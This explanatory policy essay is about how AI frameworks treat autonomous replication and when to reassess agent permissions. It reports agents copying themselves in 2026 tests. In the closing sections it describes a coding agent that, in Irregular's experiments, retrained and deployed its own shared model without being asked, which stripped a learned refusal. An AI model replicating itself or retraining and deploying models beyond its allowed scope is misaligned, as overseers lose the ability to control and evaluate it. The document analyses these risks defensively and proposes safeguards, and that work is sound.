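OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Laboratory tests in 2026 have made replication much easier to measure, and its harm could be impossible to remedy because nobody could withdraw a population of copies running on open weights. The case for tracking replication is still weakest on severity, because OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and excludes harm that depends on capabilities it already tracks, such as hacking.

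That exclusion covers much of the danger, but not all. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A model that could spread by breaking into computers would therefore already face strict safeguards, but one that rented machines with money from freelance work might not, because it would need no unusual hacking skill.

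Anthropic made the change in two stages. Its first policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint that would prompt further tests. It explained that it had chosen the trigger while still working out what the threats were, and had since decided that replication at the levels it first considered did not require the stronger safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite dropped replication from the thresholds. Anthropic's announcement gives only general reasons for the rewrite, chiefly that when models came close to a fixed capability threshold, nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed it.

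The current policy has a threshold that depends partly on agency. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for deception and for autonomous, goal-directed work. This is better than testing capability alone, because the same model could be above the threshold inside an AI company and below it in a chat window.

Osmond and Jego would probably not regret the loss of the old thresholds. They criticise the G7's code of conduct for its warning about self-replicating models, arguing that a model can only write scripts, which a badly isolated environment might run. That is true of a model on its own, but people deploy models inside harnesses that run their scripts, and such systems repeatedly copied themselves in the 2026 tests.

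Anthropic's 2024 decision was reasonable on the evidence then available, when models failed at several of the necessary steps. The evidence has since changed enough to justify bringing back something like Anthropic's checkpoint. Automatically halting development would be excessive while every successful test has used easy targets. But requiring a company to test for replication, publish the result and explain what it will do next would be a small burden, and would give some warning before models succeed against harder targets.

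### Events that call for a new assessment

A decision about permission is only as good as the facts behind it, and those facts change. The following changes should each prompt a new assessment:

| Change | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Capability and tendencies may both change | C gets a model that keeps trying after a website blocks it |
| A new tool | The agent can reach more, and may combine tools in unexpected ways | C gains a browser that is logged in to the university's systems |
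| Longer memory | Mistakes and planted instructions survive from one run to the next | C remembers a false claim and uses it in every later review |
| A bigger budget | Each error can cost more, and the agent can work for longer | D's monthly limit rises from $1,000 to $20,000 |
| A new permission | Some actions no longer wait for a person | C may now send emails without asking |
| More agents | Errors multiply, and agents can pass on bad strategies | D goes from five copies to fifty |
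| Fewer human checks | The share of harm that people catch falls | The researcher who read C's requests changes jobs |

OpenAI's framework similarly requires new testing for agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including major ones used only inside the company, and for changes such as releasing a model's weights or adding significant features. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

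A deployer should reassess before switching to a new model rather than wait for the next scheduled review, because the best models' time horizons may triple in six months. Scheduled reviews are still useful as a backstop.

Some changes in agency happen gradually, with no single date to mark them. Engin and Hand describe an AI system for dispatching emergency services that starts out advising human dispatchers. As the service grows, the system makes more of the decisions in real time, and it becomes less clear whether the dispatchers, the developers or the city's managers are responsible. Engin and Hand recommend watching for specific thresholds, such as when people can no longer check every output and start relying on samples, or when separate systems begin to behave as a group.

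The research group could set numerical limits for these. It might reassess C if the researcher approves 50 requests in a row without changing one, or if the average time spent on each request falls below ten seconds. Such limits are arbitrary, and a false alarm takes up an hour of someone's time. While the group reassesses, it can restore the agent's previous permissions, which is easy if the group raised them one step at a time.

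### When an agent changes its own model

All of these triggers depend on a person making the change or being able to notice it. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the AI security company Irregular reported experiments in which the agent made the change itself. The experiments used two copies of one open-weight model. One powered an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language, and the other powered a coding agent that maintained the application.

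At first the application failed every test query. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training or replacing a model, but the agent had access to the model's weights and training tools, and could deploy a new version. It traced the problem to the shared model, retrained it and deployed the new version. Every later run of the agent would use a model that the agent had trained.

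Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they did not always complete it. The agents were doing what they had been asked to do, using a method nobody had ruled out.

Retraining also had side effects. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes reached every service and agent that used the shared model.

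This is a modest form of self-modification. The system was built to allow it, and Irregular did not report that the agent made itself more capable in general. But it undermines any assessment that treats the model as fixed. A company could approve an agent and a day later be running a different one with the same name, tools and permissions.

OpenAI's framework has a related gap. Fortune reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the 2025 version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. The framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned model if the original was below the company's High threshold, unless there is reason to think that capability has risen significantly. A model can stop refusing a request without becoming more capable, so a test triggered only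 by a rise in capability would miss what happened in Irregular's experiment.

Irregular recommends deciding explicitly whether an agent may modify the model, and having someone evaluate and approve any modified model before it is deployed. An agent that may train a model should not also be able to deploy it on its own. A company can add a simple automatic check by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and refusing to run any model whose weights do not match it. The agent must not have permission to change that record.
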